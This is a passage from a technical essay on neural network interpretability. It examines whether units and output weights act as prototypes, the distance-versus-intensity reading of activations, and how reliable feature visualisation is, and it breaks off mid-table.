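ReLU corresponds to n = 2, where Krotov and Hopfield found features. Output units may not learn prototypes either, even though each belongs to one class and the unit with the highest total wins. In *Prototype-based interpretation of the functionality of neurons in winner-take-all neural networks*, Zarei Sabzevar, Ghiasi-Shirazi and Harati (2020) trained a network with no hidden layer and six output units per digit on MNIST. Each unit's trained weights resembled a vote by each pixel for or against that unit, not a picture of a digit.

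Each training step adds a multiple of the current image to the weights of units of the correct class and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights of all other units. The better an image of another class matches a unit, the more the step subtracts. A unit's weights end up as a weighted sum of images of its own class minus a weighted sum of similar images of other classes, and whatever the two groups share largely cancels.

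Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues then tried to recover prototypes by rewriting the trained layer as a nearest-centre rule, using the freedom described in the previous section to bring the centres close to the data. The centres looked only slightly more like digits. Accuracy fell from 96.51% to 89.12% when they dropped the extra bias terms that had made the rewriting exact. Training the distance units further restored the accuracy but made the centres look worse.

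| Method | Test accuracy | Do the weights or centres look like digits? |
|---|---|---|
| LVQ1, an early form of learning vector quantisation | 90.78% | Yes |
| Dot-product units | 96.51% | No |
| Distance units | up to 96.70% | No |
| Positive and negative prototypes | up to 96.95% | Yes, both kinds |

Each distance unit responds most strongly at a finite point, but that doesn't guarantee that the point will look like a prototype. Training pulls the point towards images of the unit's own class and pushes it away from images of other classes, so it can end up where there are no digits.

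The last row of the table is the remedy that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues propose. They give each unit a positive prototype c₊ and a negative prototype c₋ and calculate

−½ × (||x − c₊||² − ||x − c₋||²) = (c₊ − c₋)·x + constant.

The squared length of x cancels, so this is an ordinary dot-product unit with weights c₊ − c₋. During training, an image of the unit's own class pulls c₊ towards itself. An image of another class pulls c₋ towards itself, in proportion to the probability the network wrongly assigns to the unit's class. In the kitchen example, suppose that mugs average 10 centimetres tall and that the espresso cups most easily mistaken for mugs average 8. The unit then computes 2 × height − 18. Its weight of 2 is the difference between the two average heights and resembles neither of them. The 40-centimetre bucket still gets a far higher total than any mug.

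To the researchers' surprise, a unit's negative prototype looked like the same digit as its positive one, although training had updated it only with images of other digits. They attribute this to the unit wrongly attracting images that resemble its digit. This is plausible, but they also started each negative prototype as a slightly noisy copy of the positive one, so part of the resemblance may come from that starting point. The finished unit also does not determine the pair of prototypes. Moving both by the same amount in any direction perpendicular to the weights leaves the unit unchanged, and with 784 pixels there are 783 independent directions of this kind. The prototypes look like digits because training kept a separate record of each one.

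Those accounts contain useful information that the output lacks. A rule based on distances to the positive prototypes rejected 98.75% of 400 face photographs while accepting 96.70% of the test digits. A rule based on the network's ordinary confidence rejected 64.50% of the photographs and accepted 77.95% of the digits.

### When output weights match class averages

In that experiment the inputs to the output layer were pixels, which training can't change. In a deep network, training can also move the points that the last layer separates, and this can make the weights match the averages after all.

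Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images of one class move closer to their average. The class averages, measured from the average of all the data, become equal in length, with equal angles between them. Each class's weight vector in the final layer ends up pointing in the same direction as its class average, and the layer then picks the class with the nearest average.

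With three classes, the averages lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each class's weights are its average multiplied by the same constant, and the biases are equal. Because the averages have equal lengths, the class with the highest total is always the one whose average is nearest to the activation. These prototypes are averages of real activations, whereas rewriting other final layers as nearest-prototype rules may require meaningless points. The filter also matches the pattern, because once each class's activations have shrunk to a point, the only remaining variation is between the corners of the triangle. That variation is equally large in all directions of the plane, so there is no distractor for the weights to cancel.

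Even in a fully collapsed layer, the units compute dot products, so a unit gives a higher total for three times its class average than for the average itself. Collapse also describes training images, and doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar image will land near any corner. It applies only to the final layer and the activations that feed it, so a hidden unit halfway through the network may still respond to a fragment that many classes share.

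Exact collapse also needs conditions that language models don't meet. For n classes, vectors separated by equal angles in this way need at least n − 1 dimensions. The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model, predicts the next token from 50,257 possibilities using vectors with 768 coordinates, so at most 769 of its token classes could be arranged like this. The classes can't shrink to points either. The text "She poured the" might continue with "tea" in one document and "milk" in another, but the model gives it a single vector, which can't equal both class averages. The weights in such a model may still partly line up with the class averages, but how closely they do has to be measured.

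### Boundaries that pass through training points

Pilanci (2024) notes in *From Complexity to Clarity* that the mechanism behind neural collapse is not yet fully understood. The paper's theorems concern hidden ReLU units, and the geometry they describe is very different from a prototype.

The affine hull of a set of points is the smallest flat surface through all of them, such as a line for two points or a plane for three points that don't lie on one line. The unit with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 from the first section has a boundary that passes through (2, 1) and (−2, 4). On the positive side, its activation is five times the distance to the affine hull of those two points. Every boundary passes through some points, but Pilanci shows that in certain optimal networks the boundaries pass through training inputs. Each unit's positive activation is then proportional to the distance to the affine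 hull of a few training inputs, and the unit outputs zero for those inputs.

The reason, roughly, is that as long as a boundary moves without crossing a training point, the same training inputs keep the unit active, and their totals change linearly with the weights. A linear quantity has its best value at a corner of the allowed region, where the boundary passes through as many training points as it can. This argument is exact for a network with one hidden layer, enough units, no biases and a penalty based on the absolute values of the weights. (The boundaries may then also pass through points on the coordinate axes.) The usual penalty, weight decay, is based on squared weights and gives the allowed region a curved edge, so the best point need not be a corner.

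For weight decay, Pilanci proves an approximate result that holds for units with or without biases. If the data are well spread out in all directions, some network of this form has a training objective at most 1/(1 − ε) times the lowest possible, where ε measures the gaps between directions. For random Gaussian data with d coordinates and n examples, ε is at most about (d/n)^¼. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 images, that bound is about 0.34, so the objective could be up to about 1.5 times the optimum. Real digits are not random Gaussian data, so this figure only gives a sense of scale. For deeper networks, the corresponding bound on the penalty is looser by a factor of two, and the points are the previous layer's activations for training inputs.

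These theorems describe networks that are optimal or close to it, and ordinary training may stop somewhere else. Pilanci points out that even with one-dimensional data, other optimal networks can have boundaries that miss the training points. Where the description does apply, it counts against reading the preferred input as a prototype, because the training inputs that define the unit are the ones that leave it at zero (the next section covers whether a zero can signal a match). These inputs also don't form a cluster. In 784 dimensions, one boundary can pass through hundreds of training images that have nothing else in common, and it extends infinitely beyond them.

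### Responsibility as a training signal

Some losses do pull units towards groups of inputs. Suppose that a network computes distances d₁, d₂, … from an input to several components, and that training tries to increase

L = log(exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … ).

This log-sum-exp objective is high when at least one component is close to the input. By the chain rule, the derivative of L with respect to dⱼ is −rⱼ, where

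rⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … ).

The numbers rⱼ add up to 1 and are called responsibilities. For distances of 1, 2 and 3 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so training acts most strongly to reduce the distance to the component that is already nearest. If dⱼ is half the squared distance to a point pⱼ, each step moves pⱼ towards the input in proportion to rⱼ. The point settles at an average of the inputs, weighted by its responsibility for each, so it is a prototype in the sense of an average member.

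Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, argues that ordinary training follows the same rule even though nobody designed it to. EM, or expectation–maximisation, is the classical method for fitting clusters, which alternates between assigning responsibilities and updating the clusters. The paper, revised in July 2026, presents the formula as a special case of a known result in statistics. Its new claim is that common neural network losses fit the formula without modification.

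The formula holds for any numbers dⱼ, whether or not they measure a distance to a prototype. In ordinary classification, dⱼ is minus the output for class j, and the label adds a term for the correct class to the loss. Training then pulls the correct class towards the input with strength 1 − rⱼ and pushes every other class away with strength rⱼ. The same mix of adding and subtracting made the weights in Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' network look like votes. Responsibility-weighted training therefore produces averages when it only attracts, and something closer to a difference of averages when it also repels.

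The result applies to the layer whose outputs enter the loss directly. Oursland finds a different rule for attention, where a similar formula is used inside the network. An attention weight scales the error signal that reaches the corresponding value vector, but the score used to compute that weight rises only if the vector is more useful than the current weighted average. The result gives no responsibilities for the ReLU units inside an MLP sublayer, which don't compete through such a formula.

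In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) turned the idea into a small network with 64 ReLU units, trained without labels on MNIST pixels. The network has no decoder, the second layer that an ordinary sparse autoencoder uses to reconstruct its input. Its loss combines the log-sum-exp term with penalties on units whose output hardly varies and on units whose outputs are correlated. With the log-sum-exp term alone, all 64 units died, meaning their output became practically constant. Adding the variance penalty prevented this, but the units were nearly copies of one another. Adding the correlation penalty as well reduced a measure of this redundancy from 1,875 to 29.

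The weights of the full model looked like digits, with several versions of each. A linear classifier on the 64 outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% on the outputs of a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width and about 92% on raw pixels. These are averages over five runs on one easy data set. Neither model had much tuning, and an autoencoder with 64 units for 784 pixels is very different from the large dictionaries people use to interpret language models. The standard autoencoder reconstructed the input much better, which is what its loss trains it to do.

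It is doubtful that the units act as competing prototypes. Oursland reports an average entropy of 3.85 for the responsibilities, equivalent to an even split among 47 units. In the comparison with the standard autoencoder, about 17 of the 64 units were active for a typical image, which leaves 47 at zero. Zero is the smallest distance in this model, so each image's responsibility seems to be divided almost evenly among the silent units instead of going to one or a few prototypes. The log-sum-exp term was supposed to create competition, but competition was sharper without it, with an entropy of 1.99, equivalent to an even split among about 7 units. That comparison did not include the classifier's accuracy or pictures of the weights, so it is unclear whether the digits came from the responsibilities or from the two penalties.

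## Does a match show up as a high activation or as one near zero?

Treating a unit's preferred input, the one that activates it most, as a prototype assumes that a high activation signals a match. Most research on neural networks shares this assumption. It goes back to the artificial neurons of the 1940s and 1950s, and the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, rewards a high output for the correct class. Alan Oursland, whose result on responsibilities came up in the previous section, proposes instead that a hidden unit measures how far an input is from a learned prototype, so an activation near zero signals a match.

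The kitchen example shows why a match might show up as an activation near zero. The unit that computes max(0, height − 8) gives 0 for a 6-centimetre espresso cup and 32 for the bucket. The bucket's 32 is correctly read as "very unlike an espresso cup", not as "very much like a mug".

### From the Mahalanobis distance to a single unit

Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, connects the layers of a network with a measure from statistics. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a point from the mean of a group, in units of the group's own spread. For a group with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

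D² = (x − μ)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ).

Every covariance matrix has principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another and along which the group's variation is uncorrelated. Let v₁, v₂, … be vectors of length 1 in these directions, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along them. Then

D² = (v₁·(x − μ))²/λ₁ + (v₂·(x − μ))²/λ₂ + …

The square root of a single term is

|λ^(−1/2) v·(x − μ)| = |w·x + b|, where w = λ^(−1/2) v and b = −λ^(−1/2) v·μ.

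A unit with the absolute value as its activation function can therefore compute how many standard deviations an input is from the group's mean along one principal direction.

In the earlier example, the two features each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. One principal direction is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 0.2, which gives w = (1.58, −1.58). If the group's mean is (3, 1), then b = −3.16. The unit's activation is 0 at the mean and 1.58 at (4, 1). It is also 0 at (13, 11), even though that point's full Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 10.5, because the point differs from the mean only along the other principal direction, which does not affect this unit's activation.

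The activation is zero on a whole line here, and on a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Any point on that surface could serve as μ and give the same w and b, so the weights and bias don't determine a single prototype. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use the full distance instead. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a standard method that measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's activations to the mean of each class and treats the image as familiar if any of these distances is small.

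Several units together can narrow down the set of matching inputs, but only if there are enough of them. Oursland's experiments use 128 hidden units on images of 784 pixels, so the points where all 128 weighted sums are zero normally form a flat surface with 656 dimensions.

ReLU makes the prototype even less specific. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), two ReLU units with opposite weights and biases can replace one absolute-value unit, but ordinary training doesn't force units to form such pairs. A single ReLU unit is zero everywhere on one side of its boundary, and Oursland calls that entire half-space the unit's prototype surface. An espresso cup and a coin lying on the table therefore match the kitchen unit equally well. For the same reason, a typical image would match most of the units in Oursland's small digit model at once.

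The algebra also works for any unit, trained or not. Given any nonzero w and any b, we can set λ = 1/||w||², take v as the direction of w, and choose any point on the boundary as μ. The distance reading is a claim about trained networks only if it requires μ to be the mean of a real group of inputs and v to be one of that group's principal directions. Oursland expects something like this. Training should put an absolute-value unit's boundary through the mean, or perhaps the median, of the data, and a ReLU unit's boundary at the edge of a cluster, so that the unit outputs zero for the whole cluster.

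### Scaling, clipping and shifting activations

Oursland tested the reading in two preprints, both using very small networks on MNIST. For the first, *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024), Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer of either ReLU or absolute-value units, 20 times each. After training, Oursland scaled, clipped or shifted the hidden units' weighted sums just before the activation function and measured accuracy on the training images. Oursland expected scaling or clipping to disturb mainly the large activations, and shifting to disturb the small ones by moving the boundary.

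| Change to every hidden unit | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Clipped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Clipped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted up by 3% of the range | 97.99% | 97.70% |
| Shifted up by 10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
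| Shifted up by 25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

Accuracy hardly changed when Oursland scaled the sums to between 10% and 200% of their original size, or clipped them at half the maximum or higher. It started to fall when the sums were shifted by more than about 1% of their range for absolute-value units and 2% to 3% for ReLU units. Oursland concluded that these networks rely mainly on distances from the boundary and not on how large the activations are.

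The scaling result can't support that conclusion, because both readings predict it. If we multiply every weighted sum by the same positive number s, every ReLU or absolute-value activation also grows by the factor s. The output for class j changes from

uⱼ·a + cⱼ to s × (uⱼ·a) + cⱼ,

where a is the list of hidden activations, uⱼ holds the weights from the hidden units to that output, and cⱼ is the output's bias. Without the biases, the highest output would stay the highest whatever the activations meant. The biases only start to matter when s is small. Suppose that the hidden units contribute 5 to one class and 4.8 to another, and that the biases are 0 and 0.1. The first class wins by 5 to 4.9. With s = 0.01 it loses by 0.05 to 0.148. This may be all there is to the fall in accuracy at 1%. Oursland considered whether the normalisation inside the loss might explain why scaling has so little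 effect, but thought that it could not explain the fall at very small scales. The output biases can explain both.

A common shift, by contrast, changes which class wins, again under either reading. If 40 active ReLU units each gain δ, and their outgoing weights average 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for another, the gap between those two classes changes by 40 × 0.2 × δ = 8δ. The small changes add up because they all have the same sign. An upward shift also switches on units that were silent, so their outgoing weights start to affect the outputs. The usual reading is consistent with this, because if a unit detects a feature by whether its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, moving every threshold at once should cause errors.

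The shifts also changed the scale of the activations. To keep the highest activations in place, Oursland used a formula that amounts to (1 − p)z + p × r, where z is the weighted sum, r is the unit's range and p is the size of the shift. (The printed version also multiplies the first term by r, but then even p = 0 would change the activations, so this is probably a mistake.) A shift of 25% therefore shrinks the differences between images by a quarter. At 100%, the first term is zero and every image produces the same activations, so the reported accuracy of about 9% is what one would get by always choosing the same digit.

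Clipping seems more informative, but it doesn't clearly favour the distance reading. Clipping at 10% of the maximum preserves all differences close to the boundary. If those differences were what mattered, accuracy should have held up, but it fell by 11 points with ReLU and 29 with absolute values. It is also unclear how much clipping at 50% tests, because a unit's maximum comes from its most extreme image. If few images reach half that maximum, the clip changes very little.

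The accuracies are more useful than the statistical tests. Oursland describes the small changes under scaling and clipping as not significant, yet the published p-value for ReLU units scaled to 10% is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. For clipping and shifting, the p-values are below 10⁻¹⁵ even in the rows for the unchanged network, so the tests can't have compared the changed network with the unchanged one. Valle (2025) asked for clearer definitions of distance and of the alternative, which Oursland calls intensity, in a signed review, *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*. Valle also noticed that Oursland's paper seems to describe 784 hidden units where the code has 128, and doubted that we can learn much about modern networks from results with one hidden layer.

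### Forcing the correct class towards zero or away from it

For the second preprint, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) changed the networks before training instead of afterwards. Cross-entropy rewards the highest output for the correct class. If a second ReLU follows the output layer, no output can be below zero, so the correct class has to be well above zero. If a minus sign follows the second ReLU, no output can be above zero, so the correct class has to be closest to zero. Oursland built both versions with ReLU and with absolute values, expecting the networks to learn better when a match meant zero.

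| Network | Where the correct class must be | Test accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no constraint on outputs | Highest output | 96.62% (0.17) |
| ReLU2 | Far from zero | 56.31% (19.31) |
| ReLU2-Neg | Near zero | 96.46% (0.17) |
| Absolute value, no constraint on outputs | Highest output | 95.87% (0.22) |
| Abs2 | Far from zero | 95.95% (0.17) |
| Abs2-Neg | Near zero | 92.25% (2.07) |

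The ReLU networks behaved as Oursland expected, but the absolute-value networks did the opposite. Oursland acknowledges that the absolute-value results complicate the hypothesis.

A simpler explanation for ReLU2's failure is that its output units died. When a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for an image, its output and gradient are both zero, so that image can't change the unit's weights. If the sum is negative for every image, the unit is dead. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) proves that in a minimal network with one ReLU unit, the unit stays off permanently once a training step takes its weight below zero, whereas crossing zero does no harm in the corresponding smooth model. A dead unit has more ways to recover in a larger network, because changes in earlier layers may bring its sum back above zero, but here the dead units are the outputs.

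Oursland found that 33% of ReLU2's outputs were permanently inactive and that 53.5% were active for less than 5% of images. A class whose output is always zero can win only if all the other outputs are zero too. With ten classes, losing a third of the outputs therefore limits accuracy to about 67%, apart from such ties. Each class makes up about 10% of the images, so if the 53.5% includes the dead outputs, about two more outputs are positive for at most half of their own class, which lowers the limit to about 57%. Oursland reports an accuracy of 47.2%, so inactive outputs account for most of the failure without assuming any preference for distances.

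Oursland agrees that dead outputs caused the failure but attributes them to the distance bias, arguing that training drives each output down far more often than up because 90% of images belong to other classes. But the strength of each push also matters. At the start of training, all ten classes have responsibilities of about 0.1, so each image from another class pushes an output down with a strength of about 0.1, while each image from its own class pushes it up with a strength of about 0.9. The pushes cancel on average because images from other classes are nine times as common.

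The more important difference is probably how many images give an output a gradient and so keep it from dying. A successful ReLU2 output is positive for its own class and zero for everything else, so only about 10% of images give it a gradient. A successful ReLU2-Neg output, before the minus sign, is zero for its own class and positive for the other 90% of images. Abs2 is a useful control because it also has to put the correct class far from zero, but its absolute-value units can't die. It works as well as the unconstrained network. Another control would be to replace ReLU2's second ReLU with a smooth function such as log(1 + e^z), which is always positive and always has a gradient. If accuracy recovered, dead outputs would be the whole explanation.

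For Abs2-Neg's lower accuracy, Oursland's own explanation relies on the shape of the zero set. An output unit with 128 inputs has a boundary that takes 128 points to fix. Even if one of those points is an ideal prototype for the class, the boundary extends far beyond it and may pass near images of other classes. Oursland therefore tried an output layer, OffsetL2, in which each class has a single reference point μⱼ and the output is

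||αⱼ ⊙ (x − μⱼ)||,

where αⱼ contains one learned weight per coordinate and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. As long as none of those weights is zero, the output is zero at μⱼ and nowhere else, so this layer really does measure the distance to a point.

With absolute-value hidden units, OffsetL2 reached 97.56% accuracy when the correct class had to be nearest to its reference point and 97.61% when it had to be farthest. With ReLU hidden units, the figures were 97.36% and 97.33%. Oursland takes the improvement over ordinary output layers as support for the distance reading. The improvement does suggest that measuring distances to points helps in this task, although the new layer also has about twice as many parameters per class. But the network did about as well when the correct class had to be farthest from its reference point, so the result doesn't show that the network is biased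 toward prototypes.

The exact figures need some caution. Oursland reports no significant difference between the plain ReLU and absolute-value networks, with t(38) = 1.14. The means and standard deviations in the table, with 20 runs each, give

t = (96.62 − 95.87) / √((0.17² + 0.22²)/20) ≈ 12,

which is a very clear difference. The test may come from another batch of runs. The six accuracies also appear twice in the preprint, once for 5,000 rounds of training without an output bias and once for 50,000 rounds with one in most of the networks. Other passages give ReLU2-Neg about 94.9% and Abs2-Neg about 90%. In every version, ReLU2-Neg does far better than ReLU2, and Abs2 does better than Abs2-Neg. The arguments above rest on those two comparisons, so they don't depend on which figures are right.

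### What could separate the two readings

Oursland concedes in the paper on responsibilities that the computation is the same under both readings and only its meaning differs. This limits what any experiment on accuracy can show. In the 2024 study, for example, the output layer adds up weighted activations. Raising a hidden unit's activation by 1 has the same effect on the outputs whether the activation was 0.1 or 10, so that layer doesn't treat values near zero differently.

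Oursland also argues for the distance reading on the grounds that a distance has a precise statistical meaning and intensity has none. The 2024 study gives the same reason for being unable to rule intensity out. But a high weighted sum can have a precise meaning too. For two equally common classes like those in the second section, the best linear rule, w = Σ⁻¹δ, with the right bias, gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of one class. Each increase of 1 in the sum multiplies those odds by about 2.7. A high value is then strong evidence for the class, even if the input is far from the class's mean.

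These two meanings put the boundary in different places. A sum that gives the log-odds is zero halfway between the two classes, where there may be few inputs, while a sum that gives a distance is zero at the mean of a group, where inputs are usually common. We could test whether a unit in a trained network fits the Mahalanobis formula by choosing a group of inputs in advance, such as the images of one digit. If the unit fits, its weighted sums for that group should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its weights should also satisfy Σw = λw, so the filter and the pattern would point in the same direction. A network with many units and many possible groups will produce some good matches by chance, so we would have to compare the fit with that of random directions.

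Existing theory gives no clear prediction. The boundaries that Pilanci derived for certain optimal networks pass through training points, but not necessarily through the middle of a cluster. *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2020) describes a one-dimensional example in which gradient descent finds a solution that bends halfway between two data points, which is where the log-odds reading would put the boundary.

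A fairer version of the 2024 experiment would disturb small and large activations by the same amount. For each unit, one could choose two bands of activations, one just above zero and one near the top of the range, so that replacing each activation with its band's average would produce the same total change in both. Unlike a common shift, this averaging leaves each unit's average activation unchanged and switches on no silent units. Averaging the lower band should reduce accuracy more if the network relies on fine differences in nearness to a boundary, whereas averaging the upper band should reduce it more if the network relies on how strongly a feature is present.

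## How is a preferred input found, and how far can it be trusted?

Oursland's experiments, described in the previous section, disturbed activations without looking at the images that produced them. People who interpret larger networks usually start from the inputs. They look for a unit's preferred input either by ranking real inputs by activation or by constructing a new input that makes the activation as high as possible.

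### Ranking real inputs and constructing new ones

Researchers rank inputs by running every item in a data set through the network and recording the unit's activation for each. They then look at the ten or so items with the highest values. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so a unit has an activation at each position, and researchers usually average these to get one number per image. The top items are always real data, but things that occur together in the data also occur together in the list. If a unit responds to collars, most of its top photographs will show dogs, and the list alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the collar or the dog.

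Constructing an input could in principle separate them, since the search can draw a collar without a dog. The method is called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, and it looks for

x* = arg max a(x),

the image x for which the activation a(x) is highest. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, traces this formulation to Erhan, Bengio and others. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step a program calculates the gradient ∇a(x), which lists how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moves the image a small distance η along it:

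x ← x + η∇a(x).

Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

For the unit with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 from the first section, the gradient is (3, 4) wherever the unit is active. A step with η = 0.1 from (3, 1), where the activation is 3, leads to (3.3, 1.4), where the activation is 5.5. Each further step adds another 2.5, so the search never ends. With real images, the limited range of each pixel eventually stops the search, but the resulting image tends to look like noise.

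Much of the method's history therefore consists of ways to get more recognisable pictures. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) compared several techniques for finding good qualitative interpretations of higher-layer features. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several penalties on unnatural images, because earlier versions had produced less recognisable ones. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a second network, trained to generate realistic images, and obtained pictures that "look almost real". *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) popularised the technique and provided the version that most later tests use. It described the resulting images as "idealized examples", which is close to the first section's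 sense of "prototype" as an ideal or caricature.

### How much of the picture comes from the regulariser

A penalty on unwanted images is called a regulariser. With a regulariser R(x) and a number λ that sets its strength, the search becomes

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)].

For the unit above and R(x) = ||x||², the gradient of the bracket is w − 2λx. It is zero at x = w/(2λ), so λ = 0.5 gives (3, 4). Other penalties lead to other answers for the same unit:

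| Penalty R(x) | Best input for λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | (3, 4) |
| x₁² + 4x₂² | (3, 1) |
| x₁² + x₂² + 1000(x₁ − x₂)² | about (3.5, 3.5) |

The unit gives more weight to the second coordinate, but in the middle row the first is three times as large. The last penalty works like one that discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, so it makes the two coordinates nearly equal even though the unit weights them differently.

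Some choices act as regularisers without appearing in the formula, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, or stopping early. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers have tuned these choices mostly on one network, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). The same settings may give worse pictures for other networks even if their units are no harder to understand.

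Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint from May 2026, state the regulariser's role more exactly. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the highest point of a probability distribution proportional to

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor is an assumption about which images are likely, and it doesn't depend on the unit. Choosing R(x) = ||x||² means assuming that pixels vary independently around zero, which is false for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

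A better assumption would not entirely solve the problem, because the most probable point of a distribution can be very different from typical samples. Suppose that 784 pixels vary independently around zero, each with a variance of 1. The most probable image is blank, with every pixel at zero. This image has a length of 0, but nearly every image drawn from the distribution has a length close to √784 = 28.

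### Can the picture be unrelated to the unit?

A regulariser distorts the picture, but the picture still depends partly on the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues show in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023) that the picture can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They built networks in which a unit's visualisation can be changed without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data, and they call a visualisation method unreliable if this is possible.

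Their first construction uses six units. F is the output unit for feathers in Inception V1, and D is a unit that responds to donuts. E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a feature visualisation. Two further units, B and C, and a new output unit, A, amount to

B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a large number. Take k = 100, D = 7 and F = 5. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals C, which is 5. The unit A then responds to feathers exactly as F does. During a visualisation E is 0, so C is zero and A equals B, which is 7. Only the donut unit's gradient reaches the image, and the search draws a donut.

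Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every output unit, which let them swap all the visualisations in the layer or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss comes from errors by E, which was right for 99.5% of images in a separate test.

The second construction relies on optimised images usually reaching much higher activations than any photograph, so it doesn't need a classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each unit in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the term was zero for natural images. All 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. Something similar can be done to the kitchen unit. If we add 100 × max(0, width − 50) to max(0, height − 8), the output stays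 the same for the cups, the mugs and a bucket 30 centimetres wide. But among all objects whose height and width add up to at most 100 centimetres, the preferred input changes from one that is 100 centimetres tall to one that is 100 centimetres wide and completely flat.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such circuits, though a company that wanted to mislead an auditor could build them. For unaltered networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a separate check. They visualised output units in Inception V1, chosen because it is known which class each should respond to. They then fed the visualisations back into the network and compared the resulting activations with those for photographs, layer by layer. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high if the same units are relatively active for both images. They rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class score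 1 on average and photographs of different classes score 0.

In the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class, meaning that a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. The score rose only in the last third. Differences in early layers might be harmless, since those layers respond to simple things like colour and texture, but the low scores continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

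Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat further than the correlations support. A correlation over a whole layer includes many units that respond to backgrounds, so a visualisation might activate the units for paws and whiskers correctly and still score low. The correlations are more direct evidence against treating the visualisation as a typical member of its class.

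### What the highest point tells us about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose we know a function's highest and lowest values and an input that produces each. If we always guess the value halfway between them, we are never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that for neural networks, no method of interpreting this information can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any network and any method, there is another network with the same two inputs and values for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input. No method is guaranteed to tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or lowest value, either. This remains true if we also know that the function never decreases when any input coordinate rises.

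Even a plain weighted sum of two coordinates can't be recovered. If both coordinates range from 0 to 1, the functions

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

both have a lowest value of 0 at (0, 0) and a highest value of 1 at (1, 1). But at (1, 0) the first is 0.9 and the second 0.1.

The failure for weighted sums depends on the limit on the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues let every coordinate range from 0 to 1, as pixels do. If all inputs instead had the same known length R, the preferred input would be Rw/||w||, and the highest and lowest values would be b + R||w|| and b − R||w||. Together, these would determine the weights w and the bias b. The inputs to a weighted sum that directly follows a normalisation layer roughly meet this condition, but anyone who can search over those inputs can also read the weights.

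The theorems concern the worst case, including networks that training may never produce and inputs that look like random noise. They also assume one input at each extreme, while researchers usually look at several. So a preferred input isn't guaranteed to predict a unit's responses, but it could still be useful for predicting responses to ordinary photographs.

### Can people predict activations from these images?

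*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments, with ten and 23 participants, on how well people can predict a unit's activation from example images. In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and nine that produced its lowest activations. These reference images were either optimised images or real photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and were asked to choose the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

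Some researchers had argued that optimised images have an advantage because they isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants recruited online, 50 for each type of reference image, had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

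| Test | No reference images | Optimised images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
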